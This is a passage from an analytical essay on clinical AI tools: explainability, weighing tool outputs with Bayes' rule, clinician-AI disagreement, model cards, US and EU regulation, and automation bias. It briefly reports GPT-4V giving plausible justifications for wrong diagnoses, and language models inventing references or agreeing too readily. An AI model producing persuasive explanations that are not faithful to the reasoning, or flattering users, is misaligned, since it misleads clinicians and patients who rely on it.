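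The philosopher Alex John London argues that doctors already rely on treatments that nobody can explain. They prescribe lithium, for example, because trials show that it works. Mishra also argues, in the Oxford thesis *Black-box AI in Medicine*, that clinicians don't need an explanation of an opaque model's outputs to decide when to rely on it.

Blackman and Veerapen (2025), in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, reviewed 34 publications on the question and found no consensus and no trend over time. They side mostly with the reliabilists. They argue that a clinician who has other information about the patient can weigh a black box's output against it, so an explanation may help but isn't necessary. If the clinician has no other information, there is nothing to check an explanation against, and the clinician must rely on the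 tool's test results anyway.

Blackman and Veerapen also compare black-box AI with clinical practice guidelines. About half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone, yet clinicians use them every day and depart from them when a patient's circumstances require it. Blackman and Veerapen prefer this comparison to the more common one with MRI scanners, because radiologists understand the physics of MRI, even if the doctors who read their reports do not.

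The comparison with guidelines is only partly convincing. A guideline usually states its reasons and the strength of the evidence, so a doctor can see that a recommendation came from trials that included no pregnant women and set it aside for a pregnant patient. An opaque tool gives a separate output for each patient without reasons, so its user can't check whether the reasoning applies to that patient. It is also odd to defend one poorly supported source of advice by pointing to another. If half of guideline recommendations lack good evidence, doctors may be trusting guidelines too much.

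The either-or argument leaves out the most common difficulty, which is that the clinician has other information that conflicts with the output. An explanation could help a lot here. If the heat map is strongest over a few bright spots in the cyst fluid that the endocrinologist recognises as harmless, that is a specific reason to reject the flag.

The main weakness of reliabilism is that a tool's reliability depends on its setting. Blackman and Veerapen quote critics who point to a model for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during development but could not grade many of the images at a hospital in Thailand because the lighting was poor. A drug's effect usually varies less between hospitals. Blackman and Veerapen reply that clinicians can compare their patient with the people in the training data, and that an explanation would not make a model that generalises badly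 any better. Both points are fair, but the comparison only works for characteristics that someone thought to record, such as age and ethnicity. It would have revealed the lighting problem only if the developers had thought to record lighting.

A good local track record therefore justifies giving a tool's outputs some weight, and how much depends on the record. To give an output more or less weight than that for a particular patient, a clinician needs further information about the case, which may come from an explanation of the output, an examination, an old scan or a biopsy.

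### Explanations produced after the fact

Most explanations of black boxes come from a second program that approximates the model's reasoning from its inputs and outputs. Hatherley and colleagues call these post hoc explanations and set out the objections to them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that they must be partly wrong, because a completely faithful explanation would be the model itself. She also notes that a heat map shows which parts of an image the network used, but not whether they counted for or against cancer, or why. Researchers have found that some methods generate reassuring explanations even for untrained models.

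Hatherley and colleagues defend post hoc explanations on practical grounds. Human experts' explanations don't reliably describe how they reached their judgements either, and people still find them useful. An approximate explanation can help a doctor predict how the output would change if the inputs changed. They cite an experiment by Julian Senoner and colleagues in which radiologists looking for lung lesions on chest X-rays were 4.7 percentage points more accurate with AI and heat maps than with AI alone, because they more often followed the right outputs and overruled the wrong ones.

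That last result is the one that matters, because an explanation that makes people follow every output more readily doesn't help them judge whether a particular output is right. Whether an explanation achieves that result seems to depend on its type and who reads it.

### An experiment with lay people and physicians

*Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes two online experiments in which people diagnosed skin conditions from photographs. *Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026, but the figures below are from the preprint.

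In the first experiment, 623 people without medical training each saw 12 images and decided whether each showed melanoma (a dangerous skin cancer) or a harmless mole. The images were split evenly between melanomas and harmless moles, and also between lighter and darker skin. The tool was wrong about two of the 12 images for every participant. Each person judged every image once with the tool's output and once without it.

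The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of four displays, all of which showed the tool's diagnosis and its confidence. The first showed nothing else, the second added a heat map, and the third added similar images with the same diagnosis. The fourth added an explanation written by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model. The researchers gave GPT-4V the tool's diagnosis, right or wrong, and asked it to explain that diagnosis.

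Overall, lay accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.8% with AI, mostly because people recognised more of the harmless moles. The effect of each display depended on whether the tool was right:

| Display | Change in lay accuracy when the tool was right | Change when the tool was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis and confidence only | +8.6 points | −14.6 points |
| With heat map | +9.5 points | −15.3 points |
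| With similar images | +10.9 points | −17.0 points |
| With written explanation | +13.4 points | −21.1 points |

The preprint and later news reports print these changes with a percent sign, but they are percentage points. The arithmetic confirms this, since ten-twelfths of 13.4 minus two-twelfths of 21.1 is about 7.7, the overall gain that Xu and colleagues report for written explanations.

Written explanations made lay people follow the tool more, whether it was right or wrong. Compared with the bare diagnosis, they raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the tool was right and lowered it by 6.5 when it was wrong. If people kept following the tool to the same extent, the explanations would raise average accuracy for any tool that was right more than about 58% of the time. That supports using them if only the average matters, but they did not help people tell good outputs from bad ones. When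 the tool was right, lay people trusted written explanations more than heat maps or similar images, especially where dermatologists had rated the explanations as poor. When it was wrong, the written explanations made people's confidence match their accuracy less closely. In one case the tool mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma, and GPT-4V's explanation cited the mismatch between the mole's two halves, a standard warning sign of melanoma. That made the explanation plausible to someone who had never seen an unusual mole.

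In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task: typing in up to three possible diagnoses for each of 12 images, drawn from 34 conditions. The AI tool was right about 79% of the time. Unaided, the physicians listed the correct diagnosis first 11.5% of the time and anywhere in their answers 16.1% of the time. With AI, these figures rose to about 33% and 60%.

Wrong outputs hardly changed the physicians' accuracy with any of the displays, and Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist the tool's errors. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that Xu thinks clinicians check an output against a diagnosis they already have in mind, whereas lay people use the explanation to form an opinion.

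This is plausible, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it seems. Physicians who start with only 11.5% of answers correct have few correct answers to lose, so wrong outputs could often mislead them without lowering their score much. The researchers tried to allow for difficulty by giving the same task to 320 medical students, who relied on the tool more than the physicians did. But the researchers counted participants as "deferential" if they were right only when the tool was right. On a task this hard, someone who ignored the tool and knew few of the answers could also meet that definition.

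The physicians also did not follow much of the tool's correct advice. Anyone who always copied its diagnosis would have scored about 79%, more than twice what the physicians achieved with its help. They may have resisted its wrong outputs because they were generally reluctant to follow the tool.

Written explanations raised the physicians' accuracy by 17.7 points, compared with 25.8 for the diagnosis alone. This difference was not statistically significant, though news coverage emphasized it. The explanations more clearly helped physicians match their confidence to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was 0.08 without AI and 0.49 with written explanations, and the benefit remained when the tool was wrong. This could matter in practice even if accuracy on the first attempt doesn't improve, because a physician who knows when to be unsure can order a test or ask a colleague.

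Some participants saw the tool's output before making their own judgement, and others saw it afterwards. The order made no difference to average final accuracy, but among physicians given written explanations, the share classed as deferential was 19 percentage points higher when the output came first.

The written explanations in this experiment could not have revealed why the image model erred, because GPT-4V was only justifying the model's answer. The results are therefore evidence about persuasive text, which is what chatbots mostly supply, and weaker evidence about explanations that reflect a model's actual reasoning. The participants also had no patient to examine and no access to a medical history, so they lacked two of the four grounds for judging an output.

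Specialists may get more from explanations. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 dermatologists had a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 79.9% with AI alone and 82.7% when the AI also gave explanations. But 20 of them did worse with the explanations, while 34 did better and 22 stayed the same.

### Explanations that contradict what a clinician knows

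The Toronto interviewers deliberately put contradictory information in two of the seven displays they used to explain the model's estimate. When an explanation conflicted with what they knew, many participants assumed their own judgement must be wrong. Others trusted their medical knowledge and rejected the explanation. With only 16 participants, the interviews can't show how common each reaction is, but both occurred among experienced clinicians.

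A prediction can be accurate even when its explanation looks absurd, but it may still be unsafe to act on. Suppose an explanation shows that a history of asthma lowered a patient's predicted risk of dying from pneumonia. This looks wrong to a doctor, who knows that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. But the pattern may be real if hospitals treated past patients with asthma sooner and more intensively, and more of them survived as a result. The prediction could then be accurate for patients who get that treatment, but using it to justify sending a patient home could be disastrous. The doctor needs to know why the data show this pattern. The explanation doesn't reveal the reason, but medical knowledge prompts the doctor to look for it.

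### How far a flag should move a clinician

A clinician who disagrees with a tool can use Bayes' rule to combine their own estimate with the tool's output. Suppose again that the endocrinologist puts the chance of cancer at 5%, but the tool that flagged the nodule has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of only 80%. Of 1,000 such nodules, 50 are malignant, and the tool flags 45 of them. It also flags 190 of the 950 benign ones. So 45 of the 235 flagged nodules are malignant, or about 19%.

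The same calculation is quicker with odds. The tool flags malignant nodules 4.5 times as often as benign ones (90% ÷ 20%), so a flag multiplies the odds of cancer by 4.5:

odds after the flag = 4.5 × (1 : 19) = 4.5 : 19, or about 19%

The endocrinologist is still probably right that the nodule is benign. But the risk of cancer is nearly four times what it was, and someone who would leave a nodule alone at a 5% risk may well want a biopsy at 19%.

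The 19% estimate depends on the tool flagging benign nodules that look like cysts to the endocrinologist no more often than other benign nodules. This is doubtful if the tool and the endocrinologist relied on the same features of the image. Suppose the bright spots that reassured the endocrinologist tend to trigger the tool, so that it flags 50% of benign nodules with such spots instead of 20%. A flag then multiplies the odds of cancer by only 1.8, and the chance of cancer is about 9%. If the tool flagged every nodule with bright spots, the chance would stay at 5%.

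The most direct way to find the right figure would be to look up past nodules that the tool flagged but a clinician judged to be cysts, and count how many were cancer. Hospitals can rarely do this well, because clinicians seldom biopsy nodules they think are cysts.

Agreement between the tool and the clinician needs the same care. If the tool had rated the nodule benign, the calculation would have cut the chance of cancer from 5% to about 0.7%. But the agreement is much weaker evidence than that calculation implies if the tool and the endocrinologist would both mistake the same rare cancer for a cyst. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) discusses this danger as "false confirmation", in which a clinician and an AI agree and are both wrong. These errors are easy to miss because a clinician has little reason to look again once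 the tool has confirmed their opinion.

### Peer or authority

Philosophers call two people epistemic peers if they have about the same evidence on a question and are about equally good at judging it. Learning that a peer disagrees is often thought to be a reason to be less confident, since either person could be wrong. Pozzi and colleagues use Arnon Keren's definition of an epistemic authority, who differs from a peer in being someone whose word is a reason to set aside one's other evidence, rather than one more piece of evidence to weigh.

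In 2020, Thomas Grote and Philipp Berens imagined a dermatologist and an algorithm that reach different diagnoses of a skin lesion with similar confidence. The dermatologist would struggle to decide how much weight to give the algorithm's diagnosis without knowing how it was reached, but Grote and Berens thought deferring could be reasonable because the algorithm had probably learned from the opinions of several experts. Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch argued that doctors have an epistemic obligation to follow a superior AI system, although they worried that doing so would damage patient-centred care.

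The answer may differ between doctors. *Experienced dermatologists outperform AI in real-world skin cancer diagnosis* (McNulty, 2026) reports that readers with more than ten years' experience of dermoscopy (examining the skin under magnification) diagnosed 74.2% of lesions correctly. A recent AI model scored 72.2% from the images alone, about the same as mid-career dermatologists, and an older model scored 56.7%. Only the recent model was comparable to most of these specialists on this task.

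AI did better than the dermatologists on the simpler question of whether a lesion was malignant, largely because it correctly identified 94% to 97% of benign lesions. The dermatologists accepted more false alarms to miss fewer cancers. Some of their disagreements with the AI would therefore have reflected how much worse they thought it was to miss a cancer than to remove a harmless mole, and the AI's higher accuracy doesn't show that they were wrong about that.

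Pozzi and colleagues think it is a mistake to choose between treating medical AI as a peer and treating it as an authority. In their example, a 75-year-old with a history of bleeding and kidney disease has a small clot in the lung. An imaginary AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but the doctor prefers to monitor the patient closely without treatment. Pozzi and colleagues reject three rules from the literature as general policies. Deferring to the AI ignores what the doctor learned from the patient, who is stable and afraid of bleeding. Overruling the AI wastes whatever it contributed. Asking a second doctor takes time that a patient with a clot may not have, and could produce a third opinion.

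A doctor who disagrees with the system can ask what the disagreement is about. The doctor may have evidence that the system lacks, such as how well the patient looks. Both may use the same evidence but weigh it differently, for instance in estimating how much an old bleed raises the risk of a new one. Or the two recommendations may put different outcomes first, with the system's aimed at preventing another clot and the doctor's at preventing a haemorrhage. The first kind of disagreement may disappear once the doctor compares the information each used. More data might settle the second. The third should be discussed with the patient, whose view of the two risks matters more than the doctor's.

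This is more useful than ranking doctor against machine, but it has gaps. Pozzi and colleagues suggest that the doctor might settle on a short course of blood thinners as a compromise between the two views. A compromise isn't always safer than either option. If the clot is harmless, the short course adds a risk of bleeding without any benefit, and if the clot is dangerous, a short course may not be enough. They also criticise official guidelines for not saying when a clinician should overrule an AI system, but they reject any standard procedure themselves. A doctor with ten minutes to decide therefore gets little more help from them than from the guidelines.

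Clinicians tend to regard themselves as the authority. Dlugatch, Georgieva and Kerasidou (2024), in *AI-driven decision support systems and epistemic reliance*, interviewed 13 obstetricians and midwives in England about a planned AI system for monitoring babies' heartbeats during labour. The clinicians wanted accurate risk estimates and evidence of better outcomes, but they expected to judge the system's reliability by their own standards and to remain responsible for the decision. One obstetrician said that in court "you can't say, 'Oh the computer told me it's okay.'" None of them had used the system, so the interviews record their expectations rather than how they would treat its advice.

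In the thyroid case, the tool is not a peer in the philosophers' sense, because it did not have the same evidence as the endocrinologist. It is not an authority either, because its flag is no reason to disregard the examination findings. The calculation requires only the tool's error rates and a rough idea of how much its errors overlap with the endocrinologist's.

### When the AI is more accurate on average

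The case for deferring to an AI system is strongest when it is clearly more accurate than the doctors who use it. For example, a system might correctly diagnose 80% of a set of simulated emergency cases, while a group of generalist physicians working separately on the same cases correctly diagnoses 47%.

A physician who knew only these averages, and disagreed with the system about an emergency case, should choose the system's diagnosis. If the system's errors were also unrelated to the physicians', then in 100 cases the system alone would be right in about 42, the physician alone in about nine, both in 38 and neither in 11. Physicians who always deferred to the system would get 80 diagnoses right. If they overruled it in only the nine cases where they alone were right, they would get 89. If they overruled it in every disagreement, they would get 47, the same as without the system.

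For an override to be more likely to help than harm, then, the physician needs a sign that is more than about 4.5 times as common when the physician alone is right as when the system alone is right. In practice, some cases are hard for everyone, so the physician alone would probably be right in fewer than nine cases, and the sign would have to be even stronger. Strong confidence may not be enough, but a finding the system didn't have could be, such as a rash that nobody had entered in the record. In Xu and colleagues' skin experiment, people tended to do better than the AI on images with atypical or unexpected features, and the AI did better where the disease was subtle. If that pattern held elsewhere, an override would be more likely to help in an atypical case than in one with a faint abnormality.

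Simulated cases leave out much that might provide such a sign. A doctor can't press on a simulated patient's abdomen or notice that the patient looks worse than an hour ago. Real patients forget symptoms, contradict themselves and hold things back, and a doctor who has known them for years may allow for that. Emergency cases also differ from those in an ordinary clinic, where many people have nothing seriously wrong and the best decision is often to wait. In practice, a generalist can also refer a puzzling patient to a specialist.

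These omissions don't all favour the physicians. Real doctors are also tired and short of time, which could widen the gap. But the two averages come from separate work, so they don't show how accurate a physician would be with the system's help. A correct diagnosis also doesn't settle which treatment to choose. In Pozzi and colleagues' example, the doctor and the AI agree that the patient has a clot in the lung but disagree about whether to treat it.

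## Whether a tool's limits can be found and understood

An endocrinologist who wants to weigh a thyroid flag by the tool's error rates needs to find out what those rates are and which patients they don't apply to. A discoverable limitation is a known weakness of a tool that its user can find out about before relying on it. Many weaknesses aren't discoverable, either because nobody has noticed them or because those who have haven't told anyone.

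### Who knows about a limitation

Sometimes even the developer doesn't know a tool's limits. A likely example is the model for diabetic eye disease that failed on poorly lit images in Thailand. No document could have warned nurses about the lighting until someone had tried the model in similar conditions. A hospital can find such weaknesses by testing a tool on its own patients.

A developer may also know about a weakness and not publish it. Suppose the company behind a thyroid tool knows that all its training images came from adults, but describes them in its brochure only as "50,000 nodules". A doctor who uses the tool on a 15-year-old can learn about the gap only by asking the company, even if the company withheld the details just to protect a trade secret.

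Other limitations are public but hard to find. Wong and colleagues reported in a research paper that Epic's sepsis model is unreliable in the first hour of care if no blood count is available. A nurse who hasn't seen the paper, or a warning based on it, might be reassured when a patient who arrived 40 minutes ago has set off no alert.

A warning is most useful next to the output. The sepsis tool could display "no blood count yet, score unreliable" beside the number, and the thyroid tool could compare the patient's age with the ages in its training data and warn the doctor about the 15-year-old. Such warnings can cover only conditions that the software can detect and that someone thought to program. Too many warnings would also lead people to ignore them.

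Whether a published limitation counts as discoverable depends on the user. A hospital committee that spends three months choosing a sepsis tool can read the research on it. But for a doctor who has ten minutes with a patient and no time to read that research, a limitation buried in a paper is hardly different from an unpublished one.

### What a model card can and cannot tell a clinician

A model card is a short, structured description of an AI tool, usually written by its developer. DHInsights (2026) compares it to a nutrition label. The version that US rules have required since January 2025 has 31 entries, called source attributes. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a blog post on health regulation, these attributes cover who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks and limits, its training data, how the developer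 validated it, its performance, and plans for maintaining and monitoring it.

All of these describe the tool, not the patient. Suppose a card for the thyroid tool gives a sensitivity of 90%, from a test that included 500 cancers:

| Patients | Cancers in the test | Cancers flagged | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 490 | 444 | 91% |
| Under 18 | 10 | 6 | 60% |
| All | 500 | 450 | 90% |

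The 90% figure is correct but a poor guide for a 15-year-old. A better card would show results for the two age groups separately. Even then, six out of ten is compatible with a true sensitivity anywhere from about 26% to 88%, so the doctor would mainly learn that nobody knows how well the tool works in children. No card can include every combination of age, illness and scanner, and dividing the test patients into more groups leaves fewer in each.

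A card also describes the tool as the vendor supplied it. The health systems in the sepsis study by Wong and colleagues had each adjusted the model and its cut-off, so a nurse at Michigan and a nurse at Emory could read the same card for tools that behave quite differently. Each nurse most needs to know what share of alerts on their own ward turn out to be sepsis, and only the hospital can supply that figure.

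### The US disclosure rule and its removal

The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the US health department, runs a certification programme for electronic record software. Its HTI-1 rule, finalised in 2023, requires certified software that offers predictive tools to provide model cards. Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reports that certification is voluntary, but that more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified software.

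According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), the rule defines a predictive tool as technology that supports decisions by deriving relationships from training or example data and using them to produce an output. This definition is broad enough to cover both a sepsis score and a chatbot. The rule also required developers to apply risk management to these tools. Healthcare Dive reported that the information on a tool's card was for "a limited set of identified users", so the rule did not require showing the card to every clinician at the bedside.

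ONC proposed dropping the model card requirement in December 2025, less than a year after it took effect. The law firm Reed Smith reports that ONC cited a lack of demonstrated clinical utility and the White House's policy of deregulating AI. The proposal would have removed 34 of the programme's 60 certification criteria. The final rule, which Landi (2026) describes as significantly scaled back in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, removes only 14, but it still drops the model card requirement.

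The final rule, HTI-5, appeared in the Federal Register on October 28, 2026. From December 28, developers of certified software will no longer have to supply the source attributes or apply risk management to their predictive tools. ONC says the rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), is meant to reduce burden, offer flexibility and support innovation. It argues that developers will have more time for what clinicians and hospitals need, and that lower barriers to certification will give those users more choice by bringing in more competitors. It wants to rebuild the certification programme around a standard way for software to exchange health records.

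Nonalgorithmic summarises ONC's reasons for removing the cards: clinicians rarely opened them during care, the cost of compliance discouraged investment, and the safety of algorithms is a matter for the FDA and the federal rule against discrimination in health care. The health department's estimate of $1.55 billion in savings covers all of HTI-5, so it doesn't show what the cards cost.

A large majority of the public comments opposed the removal. Some pointed out that the cards' main readers had always been the hospital staff who choose and buy tools and investigate when something goes wrong, not clinicians. In a February 2026 letter solely about this part of the proposal, the California Attorney General's Office (2026) called transparency "the building block for accountability". Vendors of electronic health record software were happier with the final rule overall. Their trade body, the EHR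 Association (2026), welcomed several of the rule's changes, though its statement doesn't mention model cards.

The commenters are more persuasive about who reads the cards. If clinicians seldom open a card during care, it probably won't prevent a mistake at the bedside, but a hospital committee may still have used it to reject a tool that had never been tested on children. ONC's point about clinical utility is also weaker than it sounds, because the requirement had been in force for less than a year when the office proposed ending it, and few people could have measured its effect on patients. Still, the opponents don't have that evidence either. The comments show who might read the cards, but they don't show how many hospitals chose better tools because of them.

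Hospitals can still ask for the same information. Nonalgorithmic advises them to write the 31 attributes into their purchase contracts and to require them again with each update of the model. A large hospital group can probably insist on that, but a small practice buying the same software may have to accept what the vendor offers. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes a draft Utah law, posted in November, that would require hospitals to obtain this information before deploying a tool and to record which version they run and which patients they use it on. The draft has no bill number yet and is still open for comment.

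### The FDA's test of independent review

Since 2016, US law has exempted much decision support from the FDA's device rules, which weakens ONC's argument that the FDA looks after safety. The exemption has several conditions. The software must not analyse medical images, for example, so a tool that reads thyroid ultrasound is a device however well its developer explains it. The most important condition for disclosure is that clinicians must be able to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

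The FDA's guidance on decision support recommends that developers give clinicians the software's intended use and patients, the data it needs, a plain-language explanation of the algorithm, the evidence or training data behind it, and its results in testing. Much of this also appears in a model card. But the guidance also recommends that the output identify missing or unexpected data for the individual patient, which a model card cannot do. In the sepsis example, a clinician would need to see that the blood count was missing.

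In January 2026 the FDA loosened its reading of the law. Its 2022 guidance treated software as a device if it gave a risk score for a particular disease, or a single specific recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the new guidance, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives only one recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It still intends to oversee software for urgent decisions, because clinicians in an emergency have little time to review the software's output. The FDA therefore treats a long-term estimate of cardiovascular risk differently from a prediction for the next 24 hours.

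The change makes the clinician's review more important. A doctor who gets a list of three antibiotics has to think at least long enough to choose one, whereas a doctor who gets a single name can accept it with a click. Software could satisfy the law's condition even if nobody ever opened the explanation, because the condition requires only that the clinician be able to review it.

ONC removed the model cards partly because clinicians didn't read them, and it pointed to the FDA as the body responsible for safety. But the FDA exempts many of these tools from review on the assumption that clinicians can read much the same information and judge for themselves. If clinicians don't read it, the exemption has the same problem as the model cards. Developers also make the initial decision about whether their own software qualifies for the exemption, and they don't need the FDA's approval to sell it.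 For tools outside FDA review, Nonalgorithmic concludes, the rule against discrimination is the only federal minimum standard left. That rule could help if a tool works worse for one ethnic group, but not if it works badly for everyone.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk AI system to supply instructions for use. These must give the system's purpose, its accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances in which it could endanger health and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people. They must also help users interpret the output and explain how people are to oversee the system. An AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and needs assessment by an outside body. This definition covers most diagnostic software.

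These instructions go to the "deployer", usually a hospital or practice, so the Act doesn't guarantee that the doctor looking at a flag has read them. But it also requires that the people overseeing a system be able to understand its capacities and limitations and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept automated advice despite evidence against it. On paper, this goes further than the American rules because it covers what people understand as well as what they receive.

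As passed in 2024, the Act applies these duties to AI in medical devices from August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them to August 2028 at the latest. Either way, the duties don't yet apply in December 2026, and hospitals depend on the EU's older medical device rules, which already require instructions and warnings.

Since February 2025, a separate duty has required developers and deployers to ensure, as far as they can, that their staff have sufficient "AI literacy". How much is sufficient depends on what the staff already know and how they use the system. The Act sets no test or minimum hours of training. In November 2025, the Commission proposed replacing this duty with one requiring the Commission and national governments to encourage such training.

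### How well people read the figures

Publishing a figure is of little use if readers misunderstand it. Data literacy is the ability to read, question and explain data and probabilities, including a tool's performance figures. Doctors have often done badly at one part of it that is very important for understanding a tool's limits.

In 1978 Ward Casscells and colleagues asked 60 doctors and students at Harvard's teaching hospitals how likely someone is to have a disease that affects one person in 1,000 if they test positive on a test with a 5% false positive rate. If the test misses nobody, the answer is about 2%, but only 11 of the 60 got it right. Arjun Manrai and colleagues repeated the question for *Medicine's Uncomfortable Relationship With Math* (2014), and 14 of 61 got it right. The most common answer was 95%. A clinician who makes the same mistake with a model card that lists a 5%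 false positive rate would think that 95 of every 100 flags are correct.

The question is hard partly because it is stated in probabilities. The same question is much easier in natural frequencies, which are plain counts of people. Of 1,000 people, one has the disease and tests positive, and about 50 of the others test positive too, so about one positive result in 51 is correct. For *Using Natural Frequencies to Improve Diagnostic Inferences* (1998), Ulrich Hoffrage and Gerd Gigerenzer gave 48 physicians diagnostic problems in both formats. The physicians reasoned correctly in 10% of the problems with probabilities and 46% of those with natural frequencies.

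Later evidence supports the effect but suggests it's smaller for people in general. In a meta-analysis of 20 years of such experiments, Michelle McDowell and Perke Jacobs (2017) found that natural frequencies raised the share of correct answers from about 4% to 24%, which still left about three-quarters of people with the wrong answer.

Patients also have more basic difficulties, such as telling which risk is larger. Isaac Lipkus and colleagues (2001), in *General Performance on a Numeracy Scale among Highly Educated Samples*, found that 16% to 20% of participants, who had more education than average, wrongly answered the simplest questions about the size of risks, such as whether 1%, 5% or 10% is the largest. A fair number of patients who see a risk score of 7% on a patient portal won't be sure whether it is higher or lower than 3%, let alone whether it's worth worrying about.

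Teaching can help, at least briefly. *Helping Doctors and Patients Make Sense of Health Statistics* (Gigerenzer and colleagues, 2007) describes a course for 160 gynaecologists. Before the course, 21% chose the right answer from four options to a question about a positive mammogram, slightly worse than guessing. Afterwards, 87% did. But they had just learned the method, and the course had no control group, so the result doesn't show how many could still do it a year later with an alert on the screen and a patient waiting.

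AI tools should show counts on the label and next to the alert, such as "of 100 patients flagged on this ward, about 20 have sepsis", so that clinicians don't have to do the arithmetic. The counts have to be local, because the share of correct flags depends on how common the condition is. Using a count from a hospital with many cases at one with few would be worse than giving no count, because clinicians would understand it and believe it.

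### Whether AI training helps people catch errors

Calculating how often flags are wrong doesn't show which ones are wrong. Courses in AI for clinicians aim to teach broader lessons, such as that a language model can make up a reference or agree too readily with a suggestion in the question. The hope is that clinicians who know this will catch more errors.

A randomised trial in Pakistan gives some reason for doubt. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including in how to evaluate a model's output critically. Each physician received six written cases with advice from ChatGPT, which they could consult or ignore. For half of the physicians, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These physicians scored 73.3%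 for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who saw only sound advice.

Twenty hours of training therefore didn't make these physicians immune to bad advice. The trial can't show whether the training made them less vulnerable, because every participant had taken the course. To find out, researchers would have to randomly assign physicians to training or no training, then give both groups a mixture of right and wrong outputs.

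The mixture matters because a course could make clinicians follow both right and wrong outputs more often, as written explanations did with lay people in Xu and colleagues' skin experiment. A hospital that measured only confidence and average accuracy might consider such a course a success. It would need to count separately how often clinicians rejected the wrong outputs.

### Whether disclosure produces trust that is justified

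Clinicians say they want to understand AI tools. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* (Darla, Miltz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 57 clinicians at Emory Healthcare in early 2025, mostly from intensive care and emergency departments. All 57 rated transparency as important or very important, and 79% agreed that understanding an AI tool's outputs increases trust. Only 47% agreed that AI provides reliable insights.

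The 32-point gap between these figures doesn't quite support Darla and colleagues' conclusion that clinicians' trust depends on transparency and not on an assumption that the tools are reliable, because the figures come from two different questions. A person can agree that understanding would increase trust while having no opinion about whether AI is reliable. Many respondents probably had no opinion, since the median answer to the reliability question was the neutral midpoint and only 22 of the 57 had used AI in clinical practice. Darla and colleagues did not measure whether respondents understood any particular tool, or whether those who did trusted it more.

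Of the same clinicians, 75% would trust AI for a stable patient on the ward, but 44% would trust it for a critically ill one, and 79% thought that overreliance on AI puts patients at risk. In interviews with 11 clinicians, several worried about the data going into the tools. One emergency physician said, "There's a lot of garbage when it comes to vital signs".

Those interviews also included mock alerts, based on a real trial of a tool that picks out infected patients who may do better with a different intravenous fluid. Seven of the 11 preferred an alert with a thorough explanation and a link to the study behind it, and another two wanted a short message with the link. One nurse said she would look up the studies "when I actually have time", which fits ONC's observation that clinicians rarely open model cards during care. Eight of the 11 also preferred the alert that didn't mention AI, some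 because they were tired of the term. But a clinician who doesn't know that a recommendation came from an AI model has no reason to look for that model's limitations. These preferences are only a hint for designers, because the group was so small and several features changed between each pair of alerts.

Disclosure justifies trust only if the information is true. Developers write their own model cards, and the performance they report may not hold elsewhere. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues (2021) tested the first version of Epic's sepsis model on patients at the University of Michigan. Given one hospital stay with sepsis and one without, the model scored the one with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Epic's own documents had reported between 76% and 83%. Those figures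 may have been accurate for the patients Epic used, but a hospital that trusted the model because of them would have been wrong to do so.

The information also has to be current. An accurate card goes out of date when the vendor updates the model, the hospital changes its cut-off or a new scanner arrives. After December 28, no federal certification rule will require US developers to keep monitoring a predictive tool that hospitals are using. The information must also be relevant to the patient. The thyroid tool's 90% figure was accurate, but even if it is still current, it would mislead the doctor of a 15-year-old.

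Finally, the clinician has to understand a tool's limits, and that understanding can raise or lower trust. A doctor who learns from the card that the thyroid tool found six of ten cancers in children should trust it less with the next child, which is the card's purpose. Of the Emory clinicians, 79% agreed that understanding increases trust, but that increase is good only if the tools deserve it.

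## What makes an output something a clinician can act on

An accurate output from a tool that the clinician understands can still be useless. An output is actionable if it meets four conditions:

1. It bears on a choice that is still open.
2. It arrives in time to affect that choice.
3. It reaches someone with the authority and means to make the choice.
4. It changes what that person should do.

A red deterioration alert at RWJBarnabas Health can meet all four conditions. Nobody has yet decided whether the patient needs intensive care, the score is at most 15 minutes old, the text message goes to a team that can examine the patient and ask for a bed, and the team might not have come without it.

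Recommendations are hardest to time in emergencies. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, designed a display for teams treating badly injured children, who may need a blood transfusion or brain surgery within minutes. An early recommendation rests on very little information about the child, and a later one may come after the team has decided.

The fourth condition concerns what a clinician should do, because an output can change what clinicians do without helping patients. Baydili, Tasci and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology*, review AI tools that highlight possible growths during a colonoscopy. Across 28 randomised trials, the tools raised the detection rate for adenomas, which can turn into cancer, by about 20%, but doctors also removed more harmless tissue. In a Spanish screening programme, doctors using AI found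 more of some small growths but found advanced growths at nearly the same rate, in 34.8% of procedures compared with 34.6% without AI.

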